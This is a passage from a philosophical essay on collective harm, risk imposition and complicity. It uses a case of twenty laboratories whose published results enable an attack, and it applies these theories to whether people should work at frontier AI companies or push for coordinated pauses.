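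Barry and Øverland suspect that a closer look would usually show whether Tom contributed. Suppose that forty loads are enough to flood the island. If people throw in their waste at different times, the first forty loads kill Robinson and the other eleven have no effect. If everyone throws at once, every load probably helps to raise the water, and without any one of them Robinson would have died in a slightly different way. Whichever happened, Barry and Øverland think Tom had a reason not to shovel in his waste, because he might have become part of the set of conditions that actually caused the death. The strength of this reason depends on how likely that was and how bad the outcome would be. Whether Tom acted wrongly overall also depends on what he knew, what he would have had to give up to refrain, and whether his act benefited other people.

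If all twenty laboratories publish on the same day in version B, and the attackers pick fifteen results at random, laboratory seven's result has a 75 percent chance of being used but no chance of being decisive. In version A, if all twenty publish and the attackers pick at random as many results as they need, each laboratory's result has about a 26 percent chance of being used, roughly ten times its chance of being decisive. So Barry and Øverland's reason covers cases that Kagan's calculation misses. However, we can't multiply these chances by the number of deaths to get an expected harm. In version B, that would give 7,500 deaths for each laboratory and 150,000 for all twenty, fifteen times the real toll.

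The critic's first objection is that the proposal still leaves out people who know they will not be in the set. When Kagan's butcher sells 67 chickens, the last seventeen customers have no chance of contributing to an order. Likewise, a laboratory could escape the reason not to publish by waiting until fifteen others had published. The critic thinks some acts, such as voting for an evil politician, are in some way wrong even when the agent knows they will contribute nothing. This is less convincing for a laboratory that publishes after the attack, since it is hard to see what the laboratory has done to the victims.

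A second objection is that the reason may be outweighed too easily when the chance of being in the set is small and the act brings large benefits. The chance isn't small for the laboratories. The third, more serious objection is that it's unclear why being in the set matters at all. If a group acts wrongly by causing harm, it doesn't follow that each member does. Barry and Øverland could reply that a member changes the details of the harm. Tom's load might bring Robinson's death forward by some minutes, which seems to matter. But the critic contrasts Tom with Mary, who drives a gas-guzzling car through the desert for fun. Even if her emissions make a drought very slightly hotter, the effect on any thirsty person may be too small to count.

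The laboratories can have a much larger effect than Mary. If they publish one result a week, each of the first fifteen brings the attack forward by a week. A week's delay would have given the 10,000 victims about 190 more years of life between them, which is a good reason to hold back. But the expected-harm account can count this too, because it is an ordinary effect of publishing. If all twenty laboratories publish on the same day, this effect may disappear, leaving only the fact that the attackers used a given laboratory's result. That fact might support a claim by the victims' families for compensation, but it is less clear why it should have stopped the laboratory from publishing, when the attackers would have used another result instead.

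### Helping without making a difference

Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, thinks an act can help bring about an outcome without making a difference to it. The usual way of framing the problem overlooks this possibility, because people often assume that such an act is useless. Nefsky describes a voter who sees her vote for Hillary Clinton as real progress towards a Clinton victory, but doesn't imagine that it will make a difference. If someone insists that one vote won't decide the election, the voter will probably say instead that she is doing her civic duty or showing support. Nefsky thinks the voter was right, in an important way, to see her vote as progress.

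Her main example is Parfit's Drops of Water. Ten thousand men in the desert are intensely thirsty. Ten thousand people nearby each have a pint of water, which they can pour into a cart to be taken to the men and shared equally. Each pint adds only one ten-thousandth of a pint to each man's share, too little for him to feel. The men's thirst is relieved if everyone gives their pint, but continues if everyone keeps it.

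On Nefsky's account, giving your pint could help if, when you act, the men's suffering might continue at least partly because too few people give, and might end at least partly because enough people do. While both are possible, your pint isn't superfluous, and its potential to help gives you a reason to donate it. You no longer have that reason if the outcome is already guaranteed.

An act can cause an outcome without helping in this sense. Asker describes passengers bailing out a sinking ship with buckets, while infallible pumps will start if the water gets too high. If the passengers succeed, each bucketful is part of what kept the ship afloat, but it was superfluous because the pumps would have saved the ship anyway. Nefsky therefore requires more than a causal connection, but does not require the act to be decisive.

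Nefsky's account can give a laboratory a reason to hold back where Kagan's gives none. Suppose again that one rule determines whether all nineteen other laboratories in version B publish or none does, so that laboratory seven cannot be decisive and holding back has no expected benefit. The misuse may still happen because too few laboratories hold back, or fail to happen because enough do. Both of Nefsky's conditions therefore hold, so the account gives laboratory seven a reason to hold back. This isn't obviously an improvement, because laboratory seven knows that either everyone else will publish, which makes holding back useless, or nobody else will, which makes it unnecessary.

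In *What is the point of helping?*, Fanciullo argues that Nefsky's account gives problematic results in some cases, so that we may never have a reason to help in her sense. He adds that even if we sometimes have a reason to act when we can't make a difference, it can't be the one she identifies. In one of his cases, which Gunnemyr and Touborg discuss, mechanisms replace the other 9,999 people in Drops of Water. Fanciullo still has the intuition that you can help, though it is somewhat weaker. According to Gunnemyr and Touborg, Nefsky's account gives you no reason either way, although the men's thirst and your pint are the same as in the original case.

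Gunnemyr and Touborg's own counterexample to Nefsky's account is a game show. You and Sally stand on opposite sides of a wall, and at a signal each of you either raises a hand or doesn't. You win a million dollars each if you both raise your hands or both keep them down, and nothing otherwise. Sally raises hers. You had a reason to raise yours, and Gunnemyr and Touborg think you had none to keep it down. But Sally could have kept hers down, and then keeping yours down would have helped you both to win. Nefsky's account therefore implies that you had a reason to keep your hand down, even though you would have won nothing by doing so.

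A player who doesn't know what Sally will do might see reasons for either choice, but Gunnemyr and Touborg are asking about objective reasons, which depend on what Sally actually does. The game suggests that these reasons cannot depend only on what might have happened.

### Bringing a harm closer or pushing it away

Gunnemyr and Touborg look for a middle way between requiring that an act would cause the better outcome and requiring only that it could. They start from Touborg's 2018 theory of causation, in which a genuine process must connect a cause to its effect and the cause must also make the effect more secure. They propose that you can have a reason for or against an act because it changes how secure an outcome is, even if no genuine process connects the act to the outcome.

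Their first case is Nuclear Safety. You and Suzy are engineers at a nuclear power plant who independently notice the same problem. Each of you presses a button that safely shuts down the reactor. Either press alone would have been enough, but if neither of you had pressed, there would have been a disaster. Your press didn't decide whether the disaster happened, but without it, only one thing would have stood in the way instead of two.

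Gunnemyr and Touborg define security by comparing possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have gone. Two worlds are close at a given time to the extent that they are alike at that time. If an outcome occurs, its security is the distance to the nearest world in which it doesn't. If it doesn't occur, its security is negative, and is lower the further away the nearest world in which it does. You have a reason to do one thing rather than another if both are open to you and the first makes some better outcome more secure and some worse outcome less secure.

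In Nuclear Safety, the disaster happens only if neither you nor Suzy presses. You both pressed, so both of you would have had to act differently for the disaster to happen. If only Suzy had pressed, one changed choice would have been enough. Your press therefore made the shutdown more secure and the disaster less secure, which gave you a reason to press.

In The Lake, all three owners used the toxic paint, so two of them would have had to choose differently to save the ecosystem. If you had used the safer paint, only one more owner would have had to change. You therefore had a reason to use the safer paint, even though the lake would have died either way. The account also gives the expected answer in the game show, because it starts from what Sally actually did. She raised her hand, so keeping yours down would have turned a win into a loss.

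On this account, a reason is always a reason to choose one option rather than another. Gunnemyr and Touborg imagine a railway switch with three settings, which make a train arrive quickly, arrive slowly or derail. You have a reason to choose the slow setting rather than the one that derails the train, but no reason to choose it rather than the fast one. Similarly, a laboratory might have a reason to publish a short summary of a dangerous method rather than the full details, but no reason to publish the summary rather than nothing.

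For version B, we can measure distance by the number of laboratories that would have to choose differently. That number is six if all twenty publish and five if laboratory seven holds back.

| Other laboratories that publish | Security of the misuse if laboratory seven publishes | Security of the misuse if it holds back | Lives it saves by holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| 14 | 1 | −1 | 10,000 |
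| 5 | −9 | −10 | 0 |

Publishing makes the misuse more secure in every row, so laboratory seven always has a reason not to publish. This answers the director's claim that another publication is irrelevant when nineteen others exist. But the laboratory also has this reason when only five others publish, even though everyone knows that six public results are harmless.

### Which possibilities count

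The distances depend on which possible worlds we include, a range that Gunnemyr and Touborg call the possibility horizon. It contains at least every combination of the choices open to the people involved at the time of the act, and leaves out anything that nobody had the option of doing. As a rule of thumb, everything except people's choices is the same in these worlds as it actually was, though Gunnemyr and Touborg allow exceptions.

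On this definition, the other laboratories' determination does not matter. Even if their directors have announced a date and sworn to keep to it, the horizon includes worlds in which they hold back, as long as they still could. But if fifteen results were already public, nobody could recall them. No choice still open to any laboratory would then prevent the misuse, and laboratory seven would lose its reason to hold back.

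If software were about to release the other nineteen results automatically, the case would resemble Fanciullo's version of Drops of Water with mechanisms. Gunnemyr and Touborg say that their rule of thumb doesn't settle which horizon is right in that version. You have no reason to add your pint if the horizon includes only your options, but you do if it also includes the possibility that each mechanism fails to contribute. They count this uncertainty about the horizon as an advantage, because it could explain why Fanciullo's intuition was weaker in that case.

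They explain disagreement about The Lake in a similar way. Someone who says that the ecosystem was doomed whatever you did is treating Vanessa's and Walter's choices as fixed, and so is using a smaller horizon. On that horizon, it is correct that you had no reason to use the safer paint.

But this means that the verdict depends largely on the choice of horizon. We must decide whether to treat the other nineteen publications as fixed before we can use distances to determine whether laboratory seven has a reason to hold back. Gunnemyr and Touborg decide this using their principle that when a group could have done better, at least one member failed to do what they had reason to do. A defender of the inefficacy argument rejects that principle and can choose the smaller horizon. The account usefully shows how a laboratory's reason could fit into a general theory of reasons and causes, but it gives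 such an opponent little reason to change their mind.

Including everyone's choices also seems to create too many reasons. In criticising a different view, Nefsky imagines walking down a quiet street in her neighbourhood. If everyone in the city walked down it at the same moment, there would be a stampede, but she thinks this gives her no reason to avoid the street. If everyone's choices are included, she seems to have one, because everyone in the city could choose to go there and her walk brings the stampede one person closer. Gunnemyr and Touborg could say that the rest of the city isn't involved in the situation, but they would then need to explain why nineteen laboratories that are certain to publish are involved in laboratory seven's decision.

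Misuse raises a further difficulty, because someone has to choose to carry it out. Gunnemyr and Touborg consider the choices open at the time of the act, so an attacker who will decide next year can stay outside the horizon. But if the attacker is already at work when the laboratories publish, and could give up at that moment, the nearest world without the misuse is presumably one in which the attacker gives up. That world is equally near whether nineteen laboratories publish or twenty, so the twentieth publication no longer makes the misuse more secure. Laboratory seven would then lose its reason to hold back only because the attacker had started early. Leaving attackers out of the horizon would avoid this result, but Gunnemyr and Touborg would need an independent reason for doing so.

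One principle based on the account is that you have a pro tanto obligation not to make a harm more secure. Frank Hindriks objects that this principle is too flexible, and that it gives the wrong verdicts when other people are robustly unwilling to change what they do. Gunnemyr and Touborg (2024) reply to both objections in *Securing obligations*, and argue that Hindriks's own principle gives the wrong verdicts in cases of low probability and in cases where one cause pre-empts another. Hindriks's second objection is particularly relevant to laboratories in a race, which may be quite unwilling to let a rival publish first.

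### Harms without an exact threshold

The security account doesn't need a sharp harm threshold. Suppose 6,000 other people in Drops of Water give their pints and you keep yours. There may be no exact number of pints at which the men's suffering is fully relieved, and so no exact distance to that outcome. Gunnemyr and Touborg compare this to flying into a cloud, where it may be vague when you enter the cloud but not whether you are moving towards it.

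They support the comparison with a theory of vagueness called supervaluationism, on which a vague statement is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making its words precise. Suppose "fully relieved" means that the men get at least 9,000 pints. If you give your pint, 2,999 more people would have to give theirs to relieve the men fully, and if you don't, 3,000 would. Suppose also that "unrelieved" means that the men get at most 1,000 pints. Then 5,001 people would have to keep their water to leave the men unrelieved if you give yours, and 5,000 if you don't. Other acceptable figures would give the same result, so your pint makes relief more secure even though "relief" has no exact definition.

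This solution treats vagueness as a matter of language. *Difference‐Making Under Metaphysical Indeterminacy* considers the possibility that the world itself leaves unsettled whether a total is harmful, or whether one more contribution plays any causal role. The article argues that theories based on making a difference or on expected outcomes are hard to use as guides to action in such cases. It uses the security account to argue that there are pro tanto reasons not to make a harm more secure, even when an act neither settles the outcome nor straightforwardly affects its probability.

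The account may not carry over so easily. If it is unsettled which worlds contain the harm, the distance to the nearest harmless world may be unsettled too, and more precise wording won't settle it. Tiefensee (2022) argues that cases without a sharp threshold pose very different moral problems from triggering cases, unless some specific and arguably unlikely assumptions about causation and decision-making hold. The laboratories can probably ignore this dispute when the harm is an attack that either succeeds or fails. The dispute would matter more if each public result made it slightly easier to plan an attack, and there were no fact about how many results made planning easy enough.

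Gunnemyr and Touborg assume for simplicity that the laws of nature are deterministic, so their account as it stands doesn't cover the case in which each public result adds 2.5 percentage points to the real chance of harm. In that case, though, a laboratory can appeal directly to the probability it adds.

### How much such a reason weighs

A reason can be too weak to affect what anyone should do. According to Asker, Nefsky wants a reason that minor pleasures or conveniences don't easily outweigh. Nefsky criticises expected-value accounts partly because, in Drops of Water, a person's interest in keeping their pint might outweigh a chance of slightly relieving someone's thirst. Asker argues that Nefsky's own account also doesn't provide a weighty enough reason in all the cases she wants to cover. Gunnemyr and Touborg don't try to measure the strength of the reasons their account provides, and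 they leave open whether weighing such reasons can tell us what our obligations are.

The change in security cannot itself measure how serious a publication is. When nineteen others publish, laboratory seven's publication raises the security of the misuse from 5 to 6. When fourteen others publish, it raises that security from −1 to 1. If seriousness were proportional to the change, a publication that decided whether 10,000 people died would be only twice as serious as a superfluous one.

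It would also be a mistake for every laboratory to count the deaths in full. Suppose that nineteen others are certain to publish, and that publishing laboratory seven's result would let hospitals save 100 patients. If all 10,000 deaths weighed against publishing, laboratory seven should hold back, but then the 100 patients would die in addition to the 10,000 people who would die anyway.

Giving the reason to hold back a smaller weight also causes problems. Suppose that each of the twenty results would save one patient. If the reason is too weak to outweigh one life, all twenty laboratories may publish, saving twenty people and killing 10,000. If it is strong enough, a laboratory that knows the others will publish must let its patient die only to make the misuse slightly less secure. Gunnemyr and Touborg's principle doesn't determine which conclusion to accept. It requires that someone had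 a reason to act differently, but that reason can be very weak.

In *The Problem of Insignificant Hands*, Hindriks sets stricter conditions for when people must contribute to a good outcome. Their prospect of helping must be good enough, and they must be able to raise the probability of success to an appropriate extent. Under these conditions, the laboratory would not have to sacrifice its patient for nothing. However, Gunnemyr and Touborg point out that if all three boat owners are unwilling to use the safer paint, an account of reasons along these lines gives none of them a reason to use it. The same would be true of twenty laboratories all determined to publish.

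The reason to hold back seems most plausible if it outweighs a line on a researcher's CV but not a patient's life. It would then correct the expected-harm account in its least convincing case, where a laboratory publishes for a trivial benefit because it is certain that the others will publish too. It would not prevent the disaster in which each laboratory publishes to save one patient.

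## Taking part in what a group does together

When every laboratory publishes to save one patient, each publication can look defensible by itself even though the publications are disastrous together. Some philosophers therefore think that each publication is wrong because of what the laboratories do as a group.

The simplest version of this idea is Derek Parfit's principle about sets of acts that together harm people. To decide which acts belong to the set, Parfit proposed counting only the smallest group of people who could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. Kahn (2023), in *Essentially Aggregative Harm, Restraint, and Collectivization*, tests this rule on a case in which twenty people release one chemical into a lake, thirty release a second and forty release a third. Each chemical is harmless alone, but the three react to form a gas that kills six people. The smallest group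 who could have prevented the deaths is the twenty who released the first chemical. The rule therefore counts only their acts as wrong, although the other seventy people did much the same thing. Kahn thinks this is unfair, because it is largely luck which chemical had the fewest users.

The laboratory case has too many smallest groups. If all twenty publish in version B, any six could have prevented the misuse by holding back, and there are 38,760 ways to choose six laboratories from twenty. We could say that belonging to any one of these groups is enough to put a laboratory in the set. The set would then include all twenty laboratories and no bystanders, which seems right. But this works only because T is exactly 15. If there is no exact number of switches at which the victim of the torture machine starts to suffer, there is no smallest group either. Nefsky reports that Parfit later admitted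 his rules left out the acts he had wanted to include.

Even a correct list of members wouldn't explain why being on it makes an act wrong.

### Sharing a plan

Christopher Kutz tries to explain this in *Complicity* (2000). On his account, you take part in a collective action if you act with a participatory intention, an intention to do your part in a shared project. Nefsky illustrates this with two people building a sandcastle. Filling a bucket with water is part of the project if you mean to mix it with the sand, but not if you mean to pour it over your friend's head. Everyone who takes part can say "we did it", so each is accountable for what the group did and for its consequences, intended or not. Kutz therefore thinks the picnicker who only fetched the drinks still owes the gardener something for the ruined flowers.

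The account fits the staff of a single laboratory well. Suppose 100 people at laboratory seven work on a release. One engineer cleans the data, another writes the code, and a lawyer checks the licence. The release would probably have gone ahead without any one of them, but each intends to help bring it about, so each is one of its authors.

But this doesn't settle whether the release itself was wrong. If nineteen other laboratories also published, the director can still say that laboratory seven's release changed nothing. Kutz explains how the people who worked on a release come to share responsibility for it. To hold laboratory seven accountable for what all twenty did, he would have to show that the laboratories also shared a project.

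Suppose the twenty laboratories have no common plan. They only publish in the same journals, read one another's papers and follow the same submission rules. Kutz calls harms that arise in this way unstructured. Pollution from cars is an example, because people driving to work don't see themselves as doing their part in a project. But he also says that an act is participatory if the person thinks of it as related to what the group does, and many scientists do think of their papers as contributions to the progress of their field. If all twenty directors think this way, perhaps they are joint authors of that progress and accountable for the misuse that follows from it. But then a director who publishes only to get promoted would escape the accountability that an idealistic director bears. That can't be right, so it seems better to say that a field of this kind is not a group in Kutz's sense.

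Participation also comes in degrees. In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin propose a way to grade a person's contribution to a wrong that someone else commits. The grade depends on how bad the wrong is and how responsible the contributor is for helping, that is, whether they helped voluntarily and knew what the help was for. It also depends on the contribution itself, including how central it was, whether the contributor could have reversed it, and whether they helped plan the wrong. Sharing the wrongdoer's purpose makes the contributor more blameworthy.

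These factors separate people whom Kutz's account treats alike. An engineer who planned an open-weight release over the safety team's objections is more blameworthy than an accountant who paid the electricity bill. The engineer would be less blameworthy for providing hosted access instead, because the laboratory can withdraw it. A researcher who publishes in good faith and has never thought about misuse would score low on nearly every factor.

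### A fair share of a limited allowance

Fairness might give independent laboratories a reason to hold back even if they share no plan. In version B, fourteen publications are harmless, so we can treat them as an allowance to divide among the laboratories. If all twenty have an equal claim, a fair share is 0.7 of a publication. Since a publication can't be divided, the laboratories could draw lots for the fourteen places. A laboratory that lost the draw and published anyway would be taking more than its share, even if several winners never used their places and nobody died. Some writers on climate change say the same about people who emit more than their share of what the atmosphere can safely absorb.

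In Version A, no number of publications is harmless, so the laboratories would first have to agree on how much risk is acceptable. If they accepted a 10 percent risk, they could release four publications in total, or a fifth of a publication per laboratory.

In Garrett Cullity's version of the fairness view, when a group ought to prevent a harm and some members are making an effort to do so, it is unfair for the others to leave the work to them. Suppose six laboratories have published and thirteen are making a sacrifice by holding back. If laboratory seven also publishes, nobody will die, but it will be relying on the thirteen's sacrifice while refusing to share in it.

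Cullity accepts that there is no such unfairness if nobody has started to do the work. If all nineteen others publish, laboratory seven isn't taking advantage of anyone's restraint. His view therefore gives no reason against publishing in the case where 10,000 people die, although it gives one in the case where nobody does. The allowance version does better here, because each laboratory has used a whole publication when its share was 0.7 of one. But then the other laboratories, which have all done the same, seem to have more of a complaint than the people who died.

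### If taking part changes nothing

Nefsky thinks that participation and fairness views appeal to something that may matter morally but don't show why it gives anyone a reason to do something useless. Her example adapts a case from the philosopher Jonathan Glover, in which eight people have to push a car up a hill and six would be enough. It would be unfair for two of them to sit and watch. But suppose one of them, Small, is a healthy adult with the muscles of a two-year-old. However many others push, his pushing won't move the car any faster or make the work easier for anyone. Nefsky doesn't see how pushing could be Small's fair share of the work when it contributes nothing. If fairness requires something of him, it is some other task that would help.

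She raises the same problem for Kutz. Suppose a torturer turns her dial one notch for fifty dollars after working out that the victim won't feel the change. The torturer may intend only to earn the money without harming anyone, in which case she doesn't intend to do her part in torturing him.

One reply is that taking part in a project can express something. Kutz allows this, giving the example of voting to express membership of a political community. In Drops of Water, giving your pint might likewise express solidarity with the other donors. Nefsky answers that you could express solidarity just as well by wearing a T-shirt in support of the project, so wanting to express it gives you no particular reason to put your water in the cart.

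Her answer is convincing when the group is trying to help, but less so when it is doing harm. A torturer who wears a T-shirt against torture while turning her dial is still one of the torturers. She can stay out of the group only by leaving the dial alone, which is the conclusion the theory needed to support. Nefsky also worries that wanting to avoid accountability is a concern about yourself and not about the victim. But people can also refuse to join in torture because of what the victim is going through, and that isn't obviously self-centred.

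The laboratories also differ from Small, whose pushing is useless however many others push. Laboratory seven's result is as useful to the attackers as anyone else's, and is superfluous only because so many others have published. That makes laboratory seven more like one of the stronger people in Glover's case, who can all move the car although the group doesn't need all of them.

Nefsky agrees that Small would have a reason to push if everyone in the group were as weak as he is and it took thousands of them to move the car. She thinks this is because a push can help even if it makes no difference, so we need an account of helping before we can say what anyone's share is. Other moral theories need such an account too. Kant's test, for example, is whether you could will that everyone act on your principle. The principle "don't help those in need" fails the test, but you act on that principle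 by keeping your pint only if giving it would have helped.

If she is right, participation and fairness can't replace an account of how each act contributes to the outcome, though they can still matter once we have one. Kutz may be right about who owes an apology even if he hasn't shown who should have acted differently.

### Duties to organise and to hold back

Kahn considers contributors who have no shared plan and no way of making decisions together, and asks which duties they could reasonably reject, assuming that most people will follow the rules but some won't. This assumption counts against Parfit's smallest group. Suppose a rule told six of the twenty laboratories in version B to hold back and allowed the rest to publish. If one of the six disobeyed, there would be fifteen publications and 10,000 deaths. If the rule told all twenty to hold back, up to fourteen could disobey without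 causing any deaths.

Kahn therefore prefers a broad duty of restraint, which builds on Nefsky's account of helping. It requires people to avoid a kind of act if there is a significant risk that such acts will combine to cause serious harm, and if enough restraint could still prevent it. The duty is pro tanto and can allow exceptions. For example, a city that bans petrol cars from its centre might exempt disabled drivers. Similarly, a laboratory whose result would save many patients might be exempt, provided that few other laboratories were.

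Restraint can be burdensome, however, and people who hold back have no assurance that enough others will do the same. Kahn thinks their main duty is to collectivize, which means working with others to set up or reform an institution that can prevent the harm. A government can divide the burdens fairly, choose one rule where several would work, and enforce it, so people can be more confident that their efforts won't be wasted. Depending on the circumstances, the duty might require signing a petition, joining a political party or founding a new organisation. Kahn reserves individual restraint for harms that will arrive before an institution can deal with them.

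A laboratory can do some good by trying to organise the others even when its own restraint would do none. If the other nineteen are certain to publish unless somebody persuades them not to, laboratory seven saves nobody by quietly holding back. But if it proposes a joint delay, and there is a 1 percent chance that five others will agree, the proposal saves 100 lives in expectation, because their agreement would leave only fourteen publications. Approaching nineteen laboratories is also much easier than approaching the millions of drivers who contribute to climate change.

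AI company employees have tried something similar. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reports that 1,134 people at companies building the most advanced models signed an open letter in July 2026. According to Fortune (2026), the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. An agreement between the companies may be harder to reach. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, warns that companies would currently risk antitrust liability if they agreed to restrain themselves together. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, suggests that one company could pause first and resume training if the others didn't follow. This would combine Kahn's two duties, since the company would hold back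 in order to get the others to do the same.

### Joining or leaving a frontier laboratory

People who work at these companies disagree about whether they should be there. In November 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy for Anthropic, to help design the character of its Claude models. He thought there was at least a 10 percent chance that the technology would destroy humanity's future, and that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk. He joined because he thought working there might be the best way he could help the transition to advanced AI go well. He also expected Anthropic to do more good than harm, for example by studying dangerous behaviour in its models and sharing the results. But he didn't treat that as decisive. In line with the expected-harm account, he thought his own work could be worthwhile even if the company as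 a whole did more harm than good.

In a note, Carlsmith accepted that this might not settle the matter. A person who joins a harmful organisation should generally expect to strengthen it, though their own work may have the opposite effect. Even then, a moral rule might forbid taking part, or the person might have to follow the policy they would want everyone in a similar position to adopt. Carlsmith didn't try to resolve these questions fully, and relied instead on a fairly strong intuition that at least some of the safety researchers he knew at AI companies were right to work there. One critic replied online that Carlsmith had written a full justification for not taking the job, and suggested that he instead collectivize, in Kahn's terms, by working towards an international treaty.

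The deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio (2026), in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, relies more openly on participation. He asks employees whether they "want to be part of an effort" that may be pushing humanity towards disaster. He also argues from results, since he thinks safety work inside the companies isn't slowing the race enough and that non-profit groups such as his own, LawZero, need more people. He grants some real reasons to stay, including access to information and resources that outsiders lack.

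Many employees take both arguments seriously. According to Benton, safety researchers at these companies feel that if they stop, less conscientious people will replace them, and that if they continue, they risk participating in enormous harm. The first worry is about what would happen if they stopped, while the second remains even if stopping would change nothing.

Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, opposes the view that safety-minded employees must quit, whatever their role. "SURA" is his name for a strategy of stopping unilaterally and raising awareness. He would prefer a global pause, but fears that if one can't be arranged, the world will need careful companies with good safety teams and a lead over their rivals. Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes Alexander's comparison with Ukraine, whose army he wouldn't ask good people to desert even though he thinks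 war is evil. Pace instead imagines an AI safety company that starts building a doomsday device because a rival is building one and its own staff are more upstanding. He asks whether an employee should stay, or quit and condemn both companies.

A soldier and a doomsday engineer may be equally easy to replace, but the army is resisting a danger that someone else created, while the company is building the danger itself. If you judge a job only by its expected results, this difference matters only as far as it affects those results. On a participation view it matters in its own right, because what you share in depends on what the group is doing. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, makes this point against Alexander, arguing that his backup plan is in practice the same as racing to build powerful AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*,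 likewise thinks you need a very good reason to keep building something that might kill everyone.

There may be reasons strong enough to outweigh the wrong of taking part. Lepora and Goodin discuss the camps in Zaire for Rwandan refugees after the 1994 genocide. People who had taken part in the killing controlled many of the camps and used the aid to strengthen their position. Some aid workers left to avoid supporting the killers, and others stayed because the refugees needed help. On Lepora and Goodin's view, helping wrongdoers is pro tanto wrong but can be right overall if it does enough good. Carlsmith's case for joining Anthropic could succeed in the same way, if he is right about how much good he can do there. On Kutz's account he would still share authorship of the models he works on and would have to answer for any harm they did. An employee who speeds up the AI race, and whose only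 defence is that someone else would have done the job, has much less to set against the wrong of taking part.

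## Imposing a risk as a wrong in itself

Suppose that all twenty laboratories publish in version A and T turns out to be 35. Nobody dies, so the laboratories have no deaths to answer for, separately or together. Most people would still think it was wrong for the laboratories to take a 50 percent chance of killing 10,000 strangers. The expected-harm account also implies this, but it leaves open whether the laboratories wronged anyone in particular. Other philosophers think they wronged the people they put at risk, including those who never learn of the risk.

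Philosophers call a risk "pure" if it never turns into harm. Smith, in *Probability, Normalcy and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, borrows an example from Judith Jarvis Thomson. A loads one chamber of a revolver, spins the cylinder, aims at B, who is asleep, and pulls the trigger. The gun doesn't fire, and B never finds out. Smith points out that no amount of fun for A could justify this, that a bystander could have used force to stop A, and that the state could fairly punish A. We usually take these as signs that someone has infringed a right.

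*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström 2025) discusses the first nuclear test, in July 1945. Before the test, some physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them studied the question and found this very unlikely, though they wrote in their report that further work was highly desirable. We now know that the atmosphere could not have ignited, but the people in charge didn't know that when they went ahead with the test. If they wronged everyone else on Earth, it was because they imposed a risk that existed only relative to their own knowledge, as it does for the laboratories when T is 35.

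### What a pure risk does to people

If B suffered nothing, it is hard to see what B could complain about. Some philosophers answer that the risk was itself a harm. In *On the Harm of Imposing Risk of Harm*, Maheshwari (2021) distinguishes two versions of this claim. The first is that a risk makes people worse off simply by existing, because it frustrates their preferences or sets back their interest in autonomy. The second is that it makes them worse off through its effects, such as anxiety. Maheshwari argues that the first claim fails and that the second holds only in a narrow range of cases. B's case falls outside that range because B slept through everything.

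John Oberdiek explains the wrong of imposing a risk in terms of autonomy. *Dominating Risk Impositions* (Maheshwari and Nyholm, 2022) reports that he compares imposing a risk to laying death traps in someone's way. A person needs an adequate range of safe options to lead an autonomous life, and traps reduce that range even if the person never steps on one. Whoever lays them also claims an authority over that person's life that they don't have. Maria Paola Ferretti makes a similar argument but doesn't appeal to authority. She holds that imposing a risk is wrong because it reduces the number of options open to people.

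This works well for a factory that makes the only local park unsafe, but less well for the laboratories. If the victims of the misuse could be anyone alive, one publication in version A gives each of 8 billion people an extra risk of death of 0.025 × 10,000 / 8,000,000,000, or 1 in 32 million. Nobody would change a journey, a job or a holiday because of a risk that small, so it is hard to say which option anyone has lost.

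Maheshwari and Nyholm think the wrong can lie in the relationship between the person who imposes a risk and the person who bears it. In 2018 residents of Chandler, Arizona, slashed the tyres of self-driving cars that Google was testing there. One of the cars had nearly hit a man's ten-year-old son, and the man said he didn't want to be the company's "real-world mistake". His wife complained that nobody had asked them. Maheshwari and Nyholm interpret these as complaints about domination, which republican political philosophers define as living at the mercy of someone else's unchecked power. Their usual example is a slave whose kind master may never interfere but could, so the slave's freedom depends on the master's goodwill. Imposing a risk dominates people in this sense when someone else decides how safe they are and they can't avoid, resist or contest the decision.

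That describes a laboratory's position fairly accurately, and the risk to any one person need not be large. But a master dominates his slave even on the days he leaves him alone, and a laboratory that answers to nobody presumably has the same power over people whether or not it publishes. The account therefore gives a clear reason to put such decisions under outside control, but it is less helpful to a laboratory that has to decide now whether to publish.

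### A right that forbids making toast

The simplest explanation of B's complaint is that each of us has a right that others not expose us to any risk of harm. Smith calls this the Risk Thesis. But using a toaster risks starting a fire that kills the neighbours, and driving risks killing a pedestrian. If we may never infringe the right, nearly everything we do is wrong. Holm calls this the Paralysis Problem in *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016).

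David McCarthy accepts the Risk Thesis but denies that rights are absolute. Suppose I fall ill and will die unless I take some of your large stock of medicine, and there is no time to ask you. I infringe your right by taking it, but I act permissibly. McCarthy thinks people who make toast also infringe their neighbours' rights permissibly. Smith replies that this makes rights very easy to override. Saving a life might justify overriding a right, but it would be odd if preferring toast to plain bread could.

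Another repair is to limit the right to risks above some threshold. Robert Nozick and Thomson both discussed a case that challenges this. Suppose A picks at random from 100,000 six-chamber revolvers, only one of which contains a bullet, and then plays Russian roulette on B. The risk to B is 1 in 600,000, so if the threshold is 1 in 500,000, A infringes no right. With enough revolvers, the risk to B would be smaller than the risk from A's toaster. Yet B may still use force to stop A from playing Russian roulette, but not from making toast.

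Thomson and McCarthy suggest that the difference lies in A's intentions, since exposing B to danger is the whole point of Russian roulette. Smith answers with a case in which A's toaster is broken and someone offers to make A a slice of toast in return for playing the game with the 100,000 revolvers. A now wants only toast, but this hardly improves A's behaviour. None of the laboratories wants anyone to die either, but if Smith is right, wanting only a publication doesn't by itself excuse a laboratory for the risk.

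A threshold also gives strange results when the risk is spread over many people. In McCarthy's example, A can dump a toxic chemical in a pond, where it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of harming one neighbour, or in a river, where it has a 1 in a million chance of harming each of a million people downstream. If the threshold lies between those two figures, dumping it in the pond infringes the neighbour's right, but dumping it in the river infringes nobody's, even though the chance that this harms someone is nearly two in three if the risks are independent.

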